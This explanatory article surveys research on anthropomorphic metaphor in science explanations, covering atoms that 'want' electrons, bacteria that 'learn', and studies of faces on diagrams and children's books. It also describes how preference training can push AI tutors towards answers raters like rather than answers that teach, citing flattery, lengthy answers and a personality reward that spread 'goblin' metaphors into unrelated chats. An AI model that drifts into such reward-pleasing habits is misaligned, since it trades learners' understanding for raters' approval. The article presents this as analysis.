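# Anthropomorphic metaphor in explanations: what it does for learners, and what happens when AI training rewards it

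## What is an anthropomorphic metaphor, and how could a taste for it reach an AI tutor?

An anthropomorphic metaphor gives the subject of an explanation human wishes, thoughts or feelings that it does not have. Examples are atoms that "want" electrons, genes that are "selfish" and bacteria that "learn" to resist a drug. Such metaphors appear in classrooms, textbooks, popular science and scientists' everyday talk. Teachers like them because they are vivid and short, but many teachers also distrust them because a pupil may take them literally. Education researchers have argued about them for decades. The question now also matters for AI systems, because many people ask them to explain things. Developers train these systems partly by asking people which of two answers they prefer, and an answer can please a reader without teaching much.

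### Anthropomorphism, metaphor and purpose

Taber and Watts (1996), in *The secret life of the chemical bond*, define anthropomorphism as giving human feelings and desires to things that are not human. They distinguish it from animism, which treats a lifeless object as alive but not necessarily as a person. Metaphor, the wider category, applies some features of one thing to another and leaves out the rest. Bruni, Perconti and Plebe (2018), in *Anti-anthropomorphism and Its Limits*, argue that anthropomorphism usually works the same way. For example, someone who complains that a phone is exhausted does not think the phone is a person.

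The biologists Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *The two languages of science*, call anthropomorphisms "a special type of metaphor" and in effect suggest that one is harmless if the speaker can translate it back into literal terms. In an earlier book they had written that a cancer gene "aims to secure an unfair advantage". Literally, a mutation makes the cells that carry it grow faster, so those cells make up a growing share of the body. Some metaphors no longer need translating. When chemists say that atoms "share" electrons, hardly anyone hears a comparison with people.

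A teleological explanation cites a purpose or need as the cause of something, as in "giraffes grew long necks in order to reach leaves". Such explanations are often anthropomorphic, because a wish supplies a purpose, but teleology and anthropomorphism can each occur without the other. When the physicist Robert Millikan described an oil drop with an electron "sitting on its back", an example that Taber and Watts quote, he gave the drop a body without using it to explain anything. Talanquer (2007), in *Explanations and teleology in chemistry education*, found textbooks that explain reactions teleologically, through laws under which some quantity reaches a minimum or maximum. These laws give the reaction a "preferred direction" without attributing a mind to anything.

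Some teleological explanations are correct. Kampourakis (2020), in *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education*, defends the sentence "we have a heart in order to pump blood". Hearts that pumped blood helped their owners survive, so natural selection favoured them, and pumping blood is therefore part of why hearts exist. He rejects the claim that green beetles mutated to brown in order to hide from birds, because it assumes that a need, or an intention of the beetles or of Nature, produced the mutation. In the correct explanation, some beetles were already brown, and birds ate the green ones. Both claims use "in order to", and they differ only in the history the speaker has in mind.

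### Weak and strong anthropomorphism

Taber and Watts make a similar distinction for talk about atoms. In weak anthropomorphism, the speaker knows that atoms don't want anything and uses the word "want" figuratively to get an idea across. Strong anthropomorphism presents the want as the cause, as when someone says that sodium reacts with chlorine because it wants to. Taber and Watts write that such wording can "merely stand in place of" understanding.

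Their paper opens with an interview that shows how hard it is to find the line in practice. Taber showed a diagram of an atom to a student in her first year of advanced school chemistry, whom the paper calls Jas, and asked whether the atom was stable. She said that it was if it was on its own, even if it "wanted" to form a compound; it was "just happy on its own". Taber then tried stronger verbs, asking whether the atom liked to form compounds, desired to, enjoyed it and got its kicks from it. She laughed at one point and agreed to all of them. When he asked how the atom knew what it wanted, she replied that a sodium atom near a chlorine atom would "realise" that it could become more stable by giving away an electron, and she ended with ordinary chemistry, saying that the atom would then be at a lower energy level.

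Taber next asked Jas about single-celled animals that swim away from acid. She said they acted on instinct, without thinking, and now said of the atom, "I think it just happens". A few minutes later he described a sodium atom left over after its neighbours had reacted, and asked whether it felt jealous. "It probably does but it can't do anything about it," she said, explaining that it was no more reactive than the others. When he finally asked what feelings the atom had, she said it had none.

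Jas is only one student, and Taber supplied most of the colourful verbs. He writes on his web page *Learners' anthropomorphic thinking* that he was teasing her to see how far she would go. But "wanted", "happy" and "realise" were her own words, and she used them to explain what atoms do even though she knew that atoms do not feel. She was not a weak student, and she easily passed her end-of-year chemistry test a week later. Her remark about jealousy is hard to classify because she immediately turned it into a point about reactivity. "Jealous" may have been little more than a label for an atom that cannot displace its neighbour.

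Taber and Watts worry about strong anthropomorphism mainly because it can end the search for a cause. Many students learn that atoms react to get a full outer shell of electrons. A student who thinks that atoms *want* a full shell has an answer that feels complete, and no reason to ask about energy or electrical forces. The rule then gives her little help with hydrogen bonds or the weak attractions between molecules. They allow that imagining oneself in the atom's position may be a first stage that learners later outgrow. They also eventually replace their two categories with a continuum that includes careless habit and tentative phrases such as "as if" and "so to speak".

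Later researchers disagree about anthropomorphic explanations. Manneh, Hamza and colleagues (2018), in *The role of anthropomorphisms in students' reasoning about chemical structure and bonding*, recount Talanquer's concern that these explanations give students a false sense of understanding. They contrast this with a study by Dorion, who interviewed younger pupils about diffusion and found apparently strong anthropomorphism alongside real progress in their ideas. Zohar and Ginossar, in *Anthropomorphic and teleological explanations*, report that high-school students who accept an anthropomorphic sentence do not necessarily reason anthropomorphically.

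Whether anthropomorphism is weak or strong therefore depends on how a person uses the sentence. A teacher may write "The atom wants an electron" as shorthand, and a pupil may read it as a complete explanation. Nobody can tell from the sentence alone how a person is using it, and someone comparing two written answers has only the sentences.

### The words, the picture and the speaker

The term "anthropomorphism" also covers things that have little to do with wording. Varella (2018), in *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize*, distinguishes seeing a human face or body where there is none from attributing a mind where there is none. A cartoon face on a white blood cell is an example of the first. Designers of learning material add such faces to affect learning through emotion, a practice called emotional design. The face doesn't explain why the cell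 does anything, and the caption under it may be literal.

A human-like tone makes an AI sound like a person but doesn't change how it describes the subject matter. A tutor, human or artificial, can say "I", crack jokes and express delight at a question while describing bacteria in dry terms. Bruni and colleagues discuss a similar case in robotics, where designers give a machine an expressive face or the ability to follow a person's gaze so that people find it easier to deal with. Those features are a separate choice from how the robot might explain a subject such as chemistry.

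Tone and metaphor can change together. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts how users complained about ChatGPT's tone, which they found "oddly overfamiliar". A follow-up check of the model's verbal habits found that goblins and gremlins were appearing more often in its metaphors. A study that compares a warm, playful, metaphor-filled answer with a plain one therefore cannot show which of these features made the difference.

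### One explanation in four versions

Antibiotic resistance is a good test case because the correct explanation is short and the wrong one comes easily to mind. Here are four ways to explain why bacteria become resistant.

- Literal: "In a large population of bacteria, a few cells may carry chance mutations that let them survive an antibiotic. The drug kills most of the others. The survivors divide and pass the mutations on, so resistant cells come to make up most of the population."
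- Marked metaphor: "It is as if the bacteria learned to fight back. No single bacterium learns anything, though. A few already carried chance mutations that let them survive the drug, and after it killed most of the others, those few multiplied."
- Unmarked metaphor: "When we attack bacteria with an antibiotic, the bacteria learn to fight back. Over time they get better at defending themselves, until the drug can no longer beat them."
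- Chatty voice: "Ooh, I love this question! So, picture a huge crowd of bacteria. A few may carry chance mutations that let them survive the antibiotic. The drug kills most of the others, the survivors divide and pass those mutations on, and before long resistant cells make up most of the crowd. Isn't that neat?"

A reader who accepts the literal version believes that the mutations arose by chance, whether or not they would be useful, and that the make-up of the population changes without any cell having to improve. This version is simplified, since bacteria can also pass resistance genes to one another, but a reader can learn that later without giving up either belief.

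The marked metaphor conveys the same beliefs and adds that the population resembles a learner from the outside, because it withstands the drug better after exposure. The words "as if" signal the comparison, and the next sentence states its limit, which readers would otherwise have to work out themselves. Yanai and Lercher similarly advise scientists to tell their audience, in talks and articles, when their language becomes figurative and, if a literal translation exists, to say so.

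How the unmarked metaphor is understood depends largely on the reader. A biologist fills in the mutations and deaths without noticing. A newcomer who takes it literally has to believe that bacteria meet the drug, gain something from the experience and change in order to survive. The phrase "the bacteria" is also somewhat misleading, because it presents them as one body that changes together, while the literal account works only if the cells differ from the start. The newcomer would then hold a misconception, which is a belief that contradicts the accepted scientific account and that its holder uses in reasoning.

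This misconception is common. In *Effects of Reading Interventions on Student Understanding* (Pickett, Nielson and colleagues, 2022), 61% of 64 advanced biology students agreed, before reading any of the study's texts, that individual bacteria develop mutations "in order to become resistant to an antibiotic and survive". The researchers also searched the students' own explanations for three intuitive ways of reasoning about living things, known as cognitive construals. Human-centred reasoning means treating other organisms like people, purpose-based reasoning means taking a goal for a cause, and essence-based reasoning means assuming that all members of a kind share one underlying nature. "The bacteria learn to fight back" fits all three. This fit does not show that the phrase causes the misconception, which people may well hold already.

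The chatty version contains the same claims about bacteria as the literal one, plus the suggestion that the speaker loves the question and finds the answer neat. If an AI wrote it, a reader might understand resistance correctly but get the wrong idea about the AI.

Published explanations usually mix metaphor with literal description. Cleveland Clinic's *Antimicrobial Resistance* tells patients that microbes can "outsmart medications". The CDC's *About Antimicrobial Resistance*, a page for the public from the US disease-control agency, describes germs that "defeat the drugs" and, "to survive", develop "defense strategies". It then describes pumps that push a drug out of the cell and enzymes that break it down, and adds that surviving germs carry resistance traits in their DNA. The page gives a careful reader enough to work out the literal account, but someone reading quickly may remember only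 the battle metaphor.

### From a rater's choice to a tutor's habit

The developer of an AI tutor normally starts with a language model that already writes fluent text. The model must still learn to give good answers, and nobody can write down a formula for one. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on this kind of training, that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, so developers usually collect comparisons. A rater reads a question with two answers and marks the better one. The rater may be a paid worker, a user of the product, or another AI model. Some raters also record how much better the answer is, though developers often reduce this to a plain choice before training. A large collection of such choices is called preference data.

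Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model. It learns to give higher scores to the answers that raters chose, and after enough examples it can score answers that no rater has seen. The tutor then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, so the tutor's answers come to reflect those raters' preferences.

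Suppose raters compare the literal explanation of resistance with the unmarked metaphor and choose the metaphor 60 times out of 100. The data record their choices but usually not their reasons. Some raters may have found the metaphor livelier, others may have liked its brevity, and a few may have felt they understood it better. If raters show the same preference across many topics, the reward model will tend to score such wording higher. Training pushes the tutor towards whatever scores best, so it may come to use such wording far more than 60% of the time.

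This procedure doesn't measure learning. Lambert points out that a chosen answer is only better than the one it was compared with, and both may be wrong. In mathematics a program can often check the result and label the correct answer as the better one, but there is no such simple check for whether an explanation of resistance left a sixteen-year-old with the right idea. Raters may also be the wrong people to ask, because one who knows some biology reads "learn to fight back" as shorthand and sees no harm in it, while the student who later asks the tutor may not know what the phrase stands for.

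Lambert lists several tastes that models pick up from preference data, including flattery, long answers and certain formatting habits. Experiments are needed to test whether raters also favour anthropomorphic metaphor, but a reward can certainly spread a figure of speech. OpenAI traced the goblins in its models' answers largely to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. The reward tended to score answers with creature words higher than answers without them, and the habit spread to conversations in which nobody had selected that personality.

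## When does human-like framing help people learn?

Education researchers have a good deal of evidence that human-like framing helps people learn, but most of it concerns pictures. In a typical experiment, one group studies a lesson with plain diagrams of cells, another studies the same lesson with faces drawn on the cells, and both take a test. Only a few studies test human-like wording, which training could make more common in an AI tutor's explanations.

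These experiments measure several things that are easy to confuse. Retention tests measure how well learners recall a lesson's content, while transfer tests measure how well they apply an idea to a case the lesson did not cover. Questionnaires measure how motivated learners felt or how much they enjoyed the lesson. How well they feel they understood is separate from all of these. Greater enjoyment is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning.

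### Faces on pictures

Brom, Stárková and D'Mello (2018) pooled 33 studies that compared a neutral lesson with an emotional design, in which the graphics had faces, pleasant colours or both. Learners who saw the emotional version scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on retention and 0.32 higher on transfer. Wong and Adesope (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Emotional Designs in Multimedia Learning*, repeated the analysis with newer studies, 45 experiments in all, and found slightly smaller effects, 0.35 and 0.27. An effect of 0.35 is a useful gain from redrawing some pictures, since it means the average learner in the emotional group did better than about 64% of the neutral group.

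Motivation rose less than learning did. Wong and Adesope found a gain of 0.16 in intrinsic motivation, the wish to study something for its own sake, and no larger gain in enjoyment. Brom and colleagues had also found smaller effects on motivation and enjoyment than on learning. On average, learners in these experiments learned somewhat more and liked the lesson only slightly more, contrary to the common worry that learners like cute pictures but learn nothing from them.

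Younger learners seem to have gained most, though it is unclear how much. Wong and Adesope report a retention effect of 2.15 for elementary-school children, against 0.28 in middle school, 0.53 in high school and 0.20 in college. An effect of 2.15 is implausibly large, since it would put the average child in the emotional group above 98% of the neutral group. Few of the experiments involved young children, so the evidence that they learn more from faces is thin, and Wong and Adesope urge caution. In Brom and colleagues' earlier analysis, age made a significant difference only to motivation, which gives some support to the idea that faces interest children more than students.

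There are other reasons to be cautious about the averages. Results varied far more between experiments than chance would produce. Wong and Adesope attribute about 78% of the variation in the retention effects to real differences between the studies. They still used a statistical model that assumes the true effect is the same in every study, because a few researchers had run many of the experiments with similar materials. When the true effects differ, that model makes an average look more precise than it is. Wong and Adesope also found signs that some studies with disappointing transfer results may not have been published. Menendez, Richardson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Discovering the World of Viruses* that both analyses left out several studies in which anthropomorphic books or videos made children less likely to apply what they had learned to the real world.

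Many of the lessons changed faces and colours together, so the overall averages cannot show what the faces contributed. When Wong and Adesope separated the designs, the effect on retention was 0.55 for faces alone and 0.46 for colours alone, but only 0.28 for the two together, which is hard to explain if each helps on its own. In a more recent meta-analysis of 33 experiments, all of which added human-like features to pictures, the effects were 0.31 for retention and 0.28 for transfer, so the gain remains when lessons that changed only the colours are excluded. The retention gain was significant for learners under 18 but not for adults, while both age groups gained on transfer. The typical experiment had only about 55 participants, and most researchers tested them straight after the lesson.

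Newer experiments have had mixed results. In *The Impact of Emotional and Achromatic Visual Design on Cognitive Load*, presented at a conference in April 2026, 147 undergraduates received either an emotional design or one without colour. Those given the emotional design rated the task as harder, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they retained.

These studies don't test anthropomorphic metaphor directly, because they usually changed the pictures and kept the wording the same. One came closer by adding both human-like dialogue and human-like images to a lesson on denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers overwhelm a website with traffic. The additions affected how learners felt, but not their intrinsic motivation or test scores.

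### A virus lesson with and without faces

Mayer and Estrella (2014) ran one of the clearest of these experiments in *Benefits of emotional design in multimedia instruction*. They gave 64 college students in California five minutes to study eight slides on how a virus causes a cold. All the students read the same 442 words. About half saw six black-and-white drawings that showed the host cell, the cell that the virus infects, as a large circle and the virus as a small circle with spikes. The others saw the host cell as a red face that looked worried as the virus approached and sick once the attack began, and the virus as a blue face with fierce eyes. Every important element kept the same position and size, so the drawings with faces added no information about infection.

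The students then had four minutes to describe how a cold virus attacks the body, and the researchers counted how many of 19 ideas from the lesson each answer contained. Next, the students answered five transfer questions, including why a person might stay well after an infected person sneezes on them and what would happen to viruses if our cells developed thicker membranes.

Students who had seen the faces recalled 7.4 ideas on average, compared with 6.0 for the others, an effect of 0.69 standard deviations. On the transfer questions they gave 6.6 acceptable answers compared with 6.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mayer and Estrella then repeated the experiment with 47 students and no time limit. Students who saw the faces again recalled more ideas, 9.1 compared with 7.6, but their transfer scores were only slightly higher, at 5.6 compared with 5.1. Both groups spent a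 little under three minutes on the slides, so longer reading time does not explain the difference in recall.

The experiments found that the faces improved recall, but the groups did not differ significantly in either experiment in how appealing they found the lesson, how much they enjoyed it or whether they wanted more like it. Students who saw faces reported trying harder when they had five minutes, but not when they had unlimited time.

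It is less clear that the faces improved understanding. Mayer and Estrella measured comprehension by adding recall and transfer scores, but most of the difference in the total came from recall. They also review another team's earlier experiments with a lesson on immunisation, where faces and colours raised transfer scores by 0.80 in one experiment and by almost nothing in two later ones. These results are consistent with a small real effect on transfer, like the pooled average of 0.27, which experiments with 50 or 60 people would usually miss.

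Both versions of the lesson described a virus that "searches" for a host cell and genetic material that "recruits" the cell's enzymes. A virus cannot move by itself, so it does not literally search, but "virus searches for host cell" was one of the 19 ideas that earned a point. A student who imagined the virus hunting would have scored as well on that item as one who knew that it drifts until it meets a suitable cell. Mayer and Estrella did not test for misconceptions, and some of the extra recall may have been recall of the metaphor.

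### A singing sun on children's television

In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, *The influence of exposure to scientific inaccuracies in children's educational television*, Bonus (2017) looked at 11 science programmes for preschoolers and found some form of anthropomorphism in about a quarter of their lessons. It appeared almost twice as often in the pictures as in the words.

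Bonus then tested its effects on 78 children aged three to five, using two clips of three and a half minutes each from the cartoon *Earth to Luna*. One explained why day turns into night. The other explained why butterflies wiggle their feet, which is that they taste things with them. Chance decided which of four groups each child joined:

- The plain group saw the lesson with the human-like pictures cut out.
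- The human-like group heard the same educational song, but saw a singing sun and earth, or a singing butterfly, while the main characters turned into singing satellites or butterflies.
- The wrong-answers group saw the characters suggest three mistaken explanations, such as that the sun hides at night, and reject them later.
- The baseline group answered the questions before watching anything.

Children in the first three groups explained each phenomenon in their own words before and after watching. After watching, more children in the human-like group gave a correct fact on each topic, and fewer gave a misconception about day and night. In the plain group, the number who gave a correct fact rose only for butterflies, and in the wrong-answers group it did not rise significantly for either topic. All four groups also judged a list of ready-made explanations. Only the human-like group accepted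 more of the true explanations than the baseline group did, but the human-like and plain groups both accepted fewer of the false ones.

On this basis the dissertation credits the human-like group with the most accurate explanations, but its advantage over the plain group is less certain. When Bonus compared the two groups' explanations after the clips, children who had seen the singing sun and butterfly were not significantly more likely to mention a fact. With about 20 children in each group, an improvement can reach statistical significance in one group and fall just short in the other even if the two versions teach equally well. The human-like group clearly outperformed the wrong-answers group, but the wrong-answers clips were also harder to follow.

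Bonus had expected children to enjoy the human-like clips more, but they did not. They rated all three versions highly, which left little room for a difference. The singing sun also did not cause the confusion that critics might fear. Hardly any child in any group gave a human-like explanation, and children who had seen the human-like clips were no more likely than the others to agree that the sun talks or plays games with the earth. Children in every group were already quite willing to say that the sun and butterflies have feelings.

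These pictures accompanied a correct explanation. The song about day and night taught that the earth spins, no matter what sang it, so a child could believe the sun was happy and still learn why it gets dark. An unmarked metaphor such as "the bacteria learn to fight back" is different because its human-like part replaces the cause. Adults didn't seem to need the singing sun either. When Bonus showed the same clips to parents of preschoolers, the explanations they wrote for their children improved whichever version they had seen.

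Two storybook experiments did change the wording. Geerdts, Van de Walle and LoBue (2016), in *Learning about real animals from anthropomorphic media*, found that neither human-like language nor human-like pictures interfered with what children learned about real animals. Menendez and colleagues found that children learned about as much from an anthropomorphic virus book as from a realistic one. Both results suggest that the wording did not harm learning, but they do not show that it helped.

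### Chemistry students and their "happy" atoms

The best evidence that human-like words can be useful comes from students who chose the words themselves. Manneh and colleagues recorded nearly 12 hours of conversation among first-year chemistry students at a Swedish university, working in small groups on chemical bonding problems. The students made human-like remarks throughout, and in eight passages they used them in a sustained attempt to explain something. They used only human-like language in two of those passages and combined it with technical terms in the other six. In three of those six, they reached a reasonable explanation.

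One pair who succeeded, called Emma and Julia in the paper, had to estimate the electronegativity of the noble gases and defend their answer. Electronegativity is how strongly an atom attracts electrons in a bond, and one way to calculate it uses the ionisation energy, the energy needed to remove an electron from the atom. The pair already knew from their handout that the value was rather high, so they needed an argument for it. Julia said, laughing, that the noble gases were "satisfied" and "happy" because they had a full shell of electrons. Emma added that "they don't want to let go a single bit". Julia agreed and concluded that turning a noble gas into an ion must take a lot of energy.

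That last remark is sound chemistry and comes close to a definition of ionisation energy. Emma had mentioned ionisation energy at the start, but neither student explicitly connected it with Julia's remark. The joke about contented atoms had led them from the full shell to the energy needed to break into it. Jas, the student Taber interviewed, similarly ended her talk of what a sodium atom would "realise" with a remark about energy levels.

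Another pair, Alice and Linda, got stuck trying to say what electronegativity means. Alice suggested that an atom "wants or doesn't want electrons". Linda tried to separate this from electron affinity, which concerns the energy change when a lone atom takes up an electron, and described affinity as the "ability and need to attach an electron". Her description fits electronegativity about as well. They went on checking values in a table and never settled what either term meant.

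Emma and Julia could turn "they don't want to let go" into an amount of energy, but Alice and Linda needed to tell two kinds of pull apart and used "wanting" for both. Manneh and colleagues suggest that a teacher could have helped Alice and Linda with more human-like language, for example by describing electronegativity as an unwillingness to share electrons equally and then connecting that phrase to the technical definition.

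They present this as a hypothesis, which their study did not test. The study also did not include students who avoided human-like language, or test what anyone remembered later. The recordings do show that students can move from talking about "happy" atoms to correct chemistry in a few sentences, but Emma and Julia might have reached the correct chemistry just as quickly without the joke.

### How might it help?

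Researchers have proposed several ways human-like framing could improve learning. One is that a face draws attention to the part of a diagram that matters. A few eye-tracking studies have tested this directly. Park and colleagues (2015) found that learners looked longer at the relevant pictures when these had human-like features, and Stárková and colleagues (2019) found that such pictures attracted more attention in the first two seconds. However, someone can look at a picture for a long time and learn little from it.

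If attention is the reason, the benefit should depend on where the face is. Mayer and Estrella contrast their virus lesson with one on how lightning forms, in which colourful but irrelevant clips of lightning strikes lowered transfer scores by 0.70 standard deviations. *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements*, a conference paper from 2026, pools 50 studies of such additions, which researchers call seductive details, and finds an average loss of 0.16. A frightened face on the host cell draws attention to something the student must understand, while the same face on a cartoon doctor in the corner would probably distract. Bonus also thinks attention explains the preschoolers' results, but did not measure it. Another possibility Bonus mentions is that the change from human characters to singing satellites let the children rehearse the same lesson in a new setting, which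 is known to help.

Research findings fit poorly with the explanation most people would think of, that human-like framing makes learners enjoy the lesson more, so they work harder and learn more. Researchers have tested this often, mainly with questionnaires. Neither the students taught with the blue virus nor the children taught with the singing sun reported more enjoyment.

The pooled figures also make it doubtful that motivation explains the whole benefit. If the framing improves learning only by raising motivation, its effect on learning should equal its effect on motivation multiplied by the strength of the link between motivation and learning. On a standardised scale, that link is normally no stronger than 1, so a motivation effect of 0.16 could account for a learning effect of at most 0.16. That is less than half of the 0.35 that Wong and Adesope found for retention. The calculation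 is rough, because the two averages come from different sets of experiments and questionnaires measure motivation imprecisely. For designs that added only faces, the motivation effect was 0.64, large enough in principle to explain the whole gain in retention, so motivation probably accounts for some of the gain in some lessons.

Positive emotion can also hinder learning. In *WMC Moderates Visual-Emotional Effects on Cognitive Load in Multimedia Learning*, another conference paper from 2026, 324 high-school students studied material that varied in emotional tone, and positive emotion lowered both retention and transfer. This result counts against the general claim that cheerful learners learn more, though the experiment was not about faces or metaphors.

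The remaining explanation, and the one that bears most on wording, is that learners can organise unfamiliar material using what they already know about how someone with a goal behaves. A learner who hears that a virus "wants" to get into a cell can expect it to approach, enter and use something inside, and may remember these steps better because each one serves the goal. Menendez and colleagues suggest something similar for young children, who sometimes think of viruses as inert specks moved by other things. Imagining a virus as a living creature might at least draw their attention to what it does in the body, such as attaching to cells and replicating.

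This explanation also has the least evidence. The picture experiments do not isolate it, because a face may help just by drawing attention. The Swedish recordings show students reasoning from what atoms "want", but they have no comparison group. A proper test would compare "the virus wants to get into the cell" with an equally short and lively literal sentence, keep the pictures the same, and include questions that students would get wrong if they reasoned about goals.

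Human-like framing can easily mislead learners because it brings along everything else they know about creatures with goals, which move by themselves, look for what they need and change their behaviour when threatened. A virus does enter cells and get copied there, so the framing gives a child several correct steps, along with the false idea that the virus went looking for the cell. For antibiotic resistance, the framing gets the central step wrong, because it implies that bacteria change in response to the danger.

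## When does it create or strengthen misconceptions?

A phrase such as "the bacteria learn to fight back" does not mislead every reader, and a reader who takes it literally may already have held the false belief. To show that wording changes beliefs, researchers have to give similar learners different wording and compare their beliefs afterwards. Only a few have done this, mostly with children. Much of the other evidence comes from recorded lessons and written answers, which show how common human-like language is and who uses it, but not how it affects beliefs.

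### Animals that wanted to change

In the most directly relevant experiment, Legare, Lane and Evans (*Anthropomorphizing science*, 2013) gave 88 children aged 5 to 12 accounts of how animals had changed. The accounts explained the change by what the animals needed to survive, what they wanted, or natural selection. According to *Darwin's tales* (Adler, Fiedler and Harms, 2022), children understood selection better when the account used natural selection or need, while accounts based on desire had a negative effect.

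The need-based accounts surprisingly helped, even though they are also wrong. Needing a long neck is not why giraffes have one. Kelemen (2012) distinguishes this mistake from the claim that giraffes got long necks in order to reach leaves. That claim treats an effect of the long neck as its cause, since the neck can reach the leaves only once it is long. A need at least comes before the change, but both explanations leave out how the neck got longer.

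That gap may be why accounts based on need did less harm than those based on desire. A child who hears that giraffes needed longer necks can still ask how they got them, and a teacher can answer with births, deaths and inheritance. If the child hears that giraffes wanted longer necks, the question seems already answered, since children know that people try to get what they want. Legare and her colleagues suggested that stories about survival needs could be a stepping stone towards natural selection. This reading goes somewhat beyond the result, though, and 88 children is a small sample for three kinds of account and such a wide age range.

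Children can also form misconceptions when an explanation doesn't mention a wish. Emmons and Kelemen (2015) told children aged five to eight about the bodies and habits of invented animals, and asked whether other members of the species might differ. Emmons and colleagues (2017) report that the seven- and eight-year-olds were more likely to deny it when the description explained what a trait was useful for. Natural selection depends on such differences. If every giraffe has the same neck, no giraffe can do better than its neighbours by having a longer one, and the species can change only if all its members change together. Telling a child what a neck is good for, even accurately, can therefore make the child more likely to misunderstand how it evolved.

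Children probably meet such language early. Adler and colleagues analysed 31 books that introduce evolution to young children and found that most conveyed misconceptions, including the idea that animals change on purpose.

### Do cavies talk?

Ganea, Canfield and colleagues (2014) tested younger children and a simpler kind of belief in *Do cavies talk?*. They made picture books about cavies (small rodents), oxpeckers and handfish, three animals that few children know. In the first experiment, 70 children aged three to five saw realistic drawings. Some heard plain facts about each animal, while others heard the same facts in a story where, for instance, a mother cavy tucks her babies into bed and tells them not to be afraid.

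After each book, a second researcher showed the child a photograph of the real animal, said she knew nothing about it and asked for help with yes-or-no questions. Some were about facts from the book, and others were about whether the animal had human traits, such as whether cavies talk or handfish can feel proud.

The human-like wording did not significantly reduce how many facts the children learned, but it made them more willing to say that real animals have human traits. Children who had heard the plain version accepted 47% of these traits, compared with 63% for those who had heard the story version. The wording affected answers about behaviour and emotions but not about social life, such as whether oxpeckers have friends. Most children said yes to the social questions whichever book they had heard.

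A second experiment used drawings of the animals dressed and acting like people, again with either plain or human-like words. It also included five-year-olds who answered the questions without hearing any book. The results for five-year-olds in both experiments were as follows.

| What the five-year-olds saw and heard | Human traits they accepted |
|---|---|
| Realistic pictures, factual words | 37% |
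| Human-like pictures, factual words | 44% |
| No book | 50% |
| Realistic pictures, human-like words | 60% |
| Human-like pictures, human-like words | 71% |

Human-like words seem to have mattered more than human-like pictures. When the pictures were human-like, children also learned fewer facts if the words were human-like too. This happened mainly among three-year-olds, whose score fell from 90% to 75%.

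The "no book" group helps show whether the stories created a belief or the factual books removed one. Ganea and colleagues conclude that the human-like books made children more likely to accept the traits than they were to begin with. Acceptance was higher, at 71% compared with 50%, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Only the difference between 71% and 37% was clearly significant. Each figure in the table comes from fewer than 20 children. The baseline is also hard to interpret, because children who guessed at random would also accept half the traits.

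A more basic difficulty is that the questions about human traits covered things the animals had done in the story. A child who said that cavies talk had just heard an adult read a book in which a cavy talked, so she may have believed the book. The result is still useful, because it shows that neither the photograph nor the researcher's emphasis on the word "real" was enough to make children set the story aside. But "the cavy talks" doesn't stand for a real process that an informed reader can reconstruct, as "the bacteria learn" does.

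In *Humans (really) are animals*, Waxman and colleagues (2014) tested how children reasoned about a fact their book had not stated. They read five-year-olds either a story about the Berenstain Bears, a cartoon family who live much as people do, or an animal encyclopedia. According to Ganea and colleagues, children who heard the bear story were less likely to extend a new biological fact about one animal to other animals. The story had apparently changed how they reasoned about animals in general. But Geerdts and colleagues found that storybooks with human-like animals did not interfere with learning about real animals, so the effect does not always appear.

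### What lecturers and students say

Older students often hear this language. Betz, Leffers and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Construal-Consistent Instructor Language in the Undergraduate Biology Classroom*, recorded 90 biology classes, five from each of 18 courses at two American universities. They divided the transcripts into one-minute pieces, kept the roughly 4,900 that contained some biology, and looked for language that fitted each of the three cognitive construals. In an average class, language fitting at least one construal appeared in 43% of the biology minutes at the public university and 60% at the private one.

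| Type of language | Example from a class | Classes containing it (public, private) | Range across classes, as a share of biology minutes (public, private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-centred | "Cells want to talk to one another" | 100%, 100% | 4–49%, 18–97% |
| Purpose-based | "Cacti have spikes in order to ward off their predators" | 98%, 96% | 0–27%, 0–47% |
| Essence-based | "All plants contain chloroplasts" | 84%, 96% | 0–26%, 0–50% |

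Human-centred language was about four times as common as either of the other types, but much of it was not anthropomorphic metaphor. The category also includes comparisons with machines, such as likening DNA replication to a copy machine, and examples from the human body, such as lactic acid building up in runners' muscles. At the private university, human examples alone appeared in about a quarter of the biology minutes. A lecturer who says that all plants contain chloroplasts is also unlikely to give students a misconception.

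Betz and colleagues did not test any students, and they stress that they are not blaming lecturers for what students believe. Some of their evidence suggests that misconceptions can be common even when lectures don't encourage them. Lecturers almost never described humans as biologically separate from other species, doing so in fewer than 1 in 200 minutes of biology lectures. Yet in an earlier study by Shtulman, 38% of high-school and university students agreed that the origin of human beings needs a different explanation from the origin of other species. Intuitive ideas also persist despite a great deal of teaching. Betz and colleagues cite an experiment in which biology professors, like undergraduates, were slower and less accurate at confirming that plants are alive than at confirming that animals are.

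In *Spontaneous Anthropocentric Language Use in University Students' Explanations of Biological Concepts*, Nielson, Pitt and colleagues (2025) asked 807 undergraduates at two American universities open-ended questions about five core ideas in biology, including evolution. Most students used language that fitted at least one construal, and the amount varied by topic. Students who used such language also agreed more strongly with statements of common misconceptions, and human-centred language accounted for the link. A 2026 conference poster, *Anthropocentric Thinking about Antibiotic Resistance and Ecosystems*, also reports a high correlation between human-centred language and misconceptions, and concludes that human-centred thinking "influences" them.

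A correlation between anthropomorphic language and misconceptions cannot show that the language creates or strengthens them. A student who believes that bacteria change because they are trying to survive will probably say so when asked to explain resistance, and will agree with the same idea in a list of statements. Both responses reflect the belief, and neither caused the other. Another student who knows little biology may explain bacteria as if they were people and also agree with any statement that sounds plausible. Both students would add to the correlation even if anthropomorphic language had never misled anybody.

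"Human-centred" may also cover answers that contain no metaphor. *Health Literacy and Interventions on Antibiotics Use and AMR in Younger Generations*, a 2025 review, reports surveys from Canada, the UK and Italy in which between 22% and 78% of students confused resistance in bacteria with resistance in people or animals. A student who writes that "your body becomes resistant to the antibiotic" makes this mistake about humans without describing bacteria as if they were people. If many answers were like hers, the link would be weak evidence about anthropomorphic metaphor.

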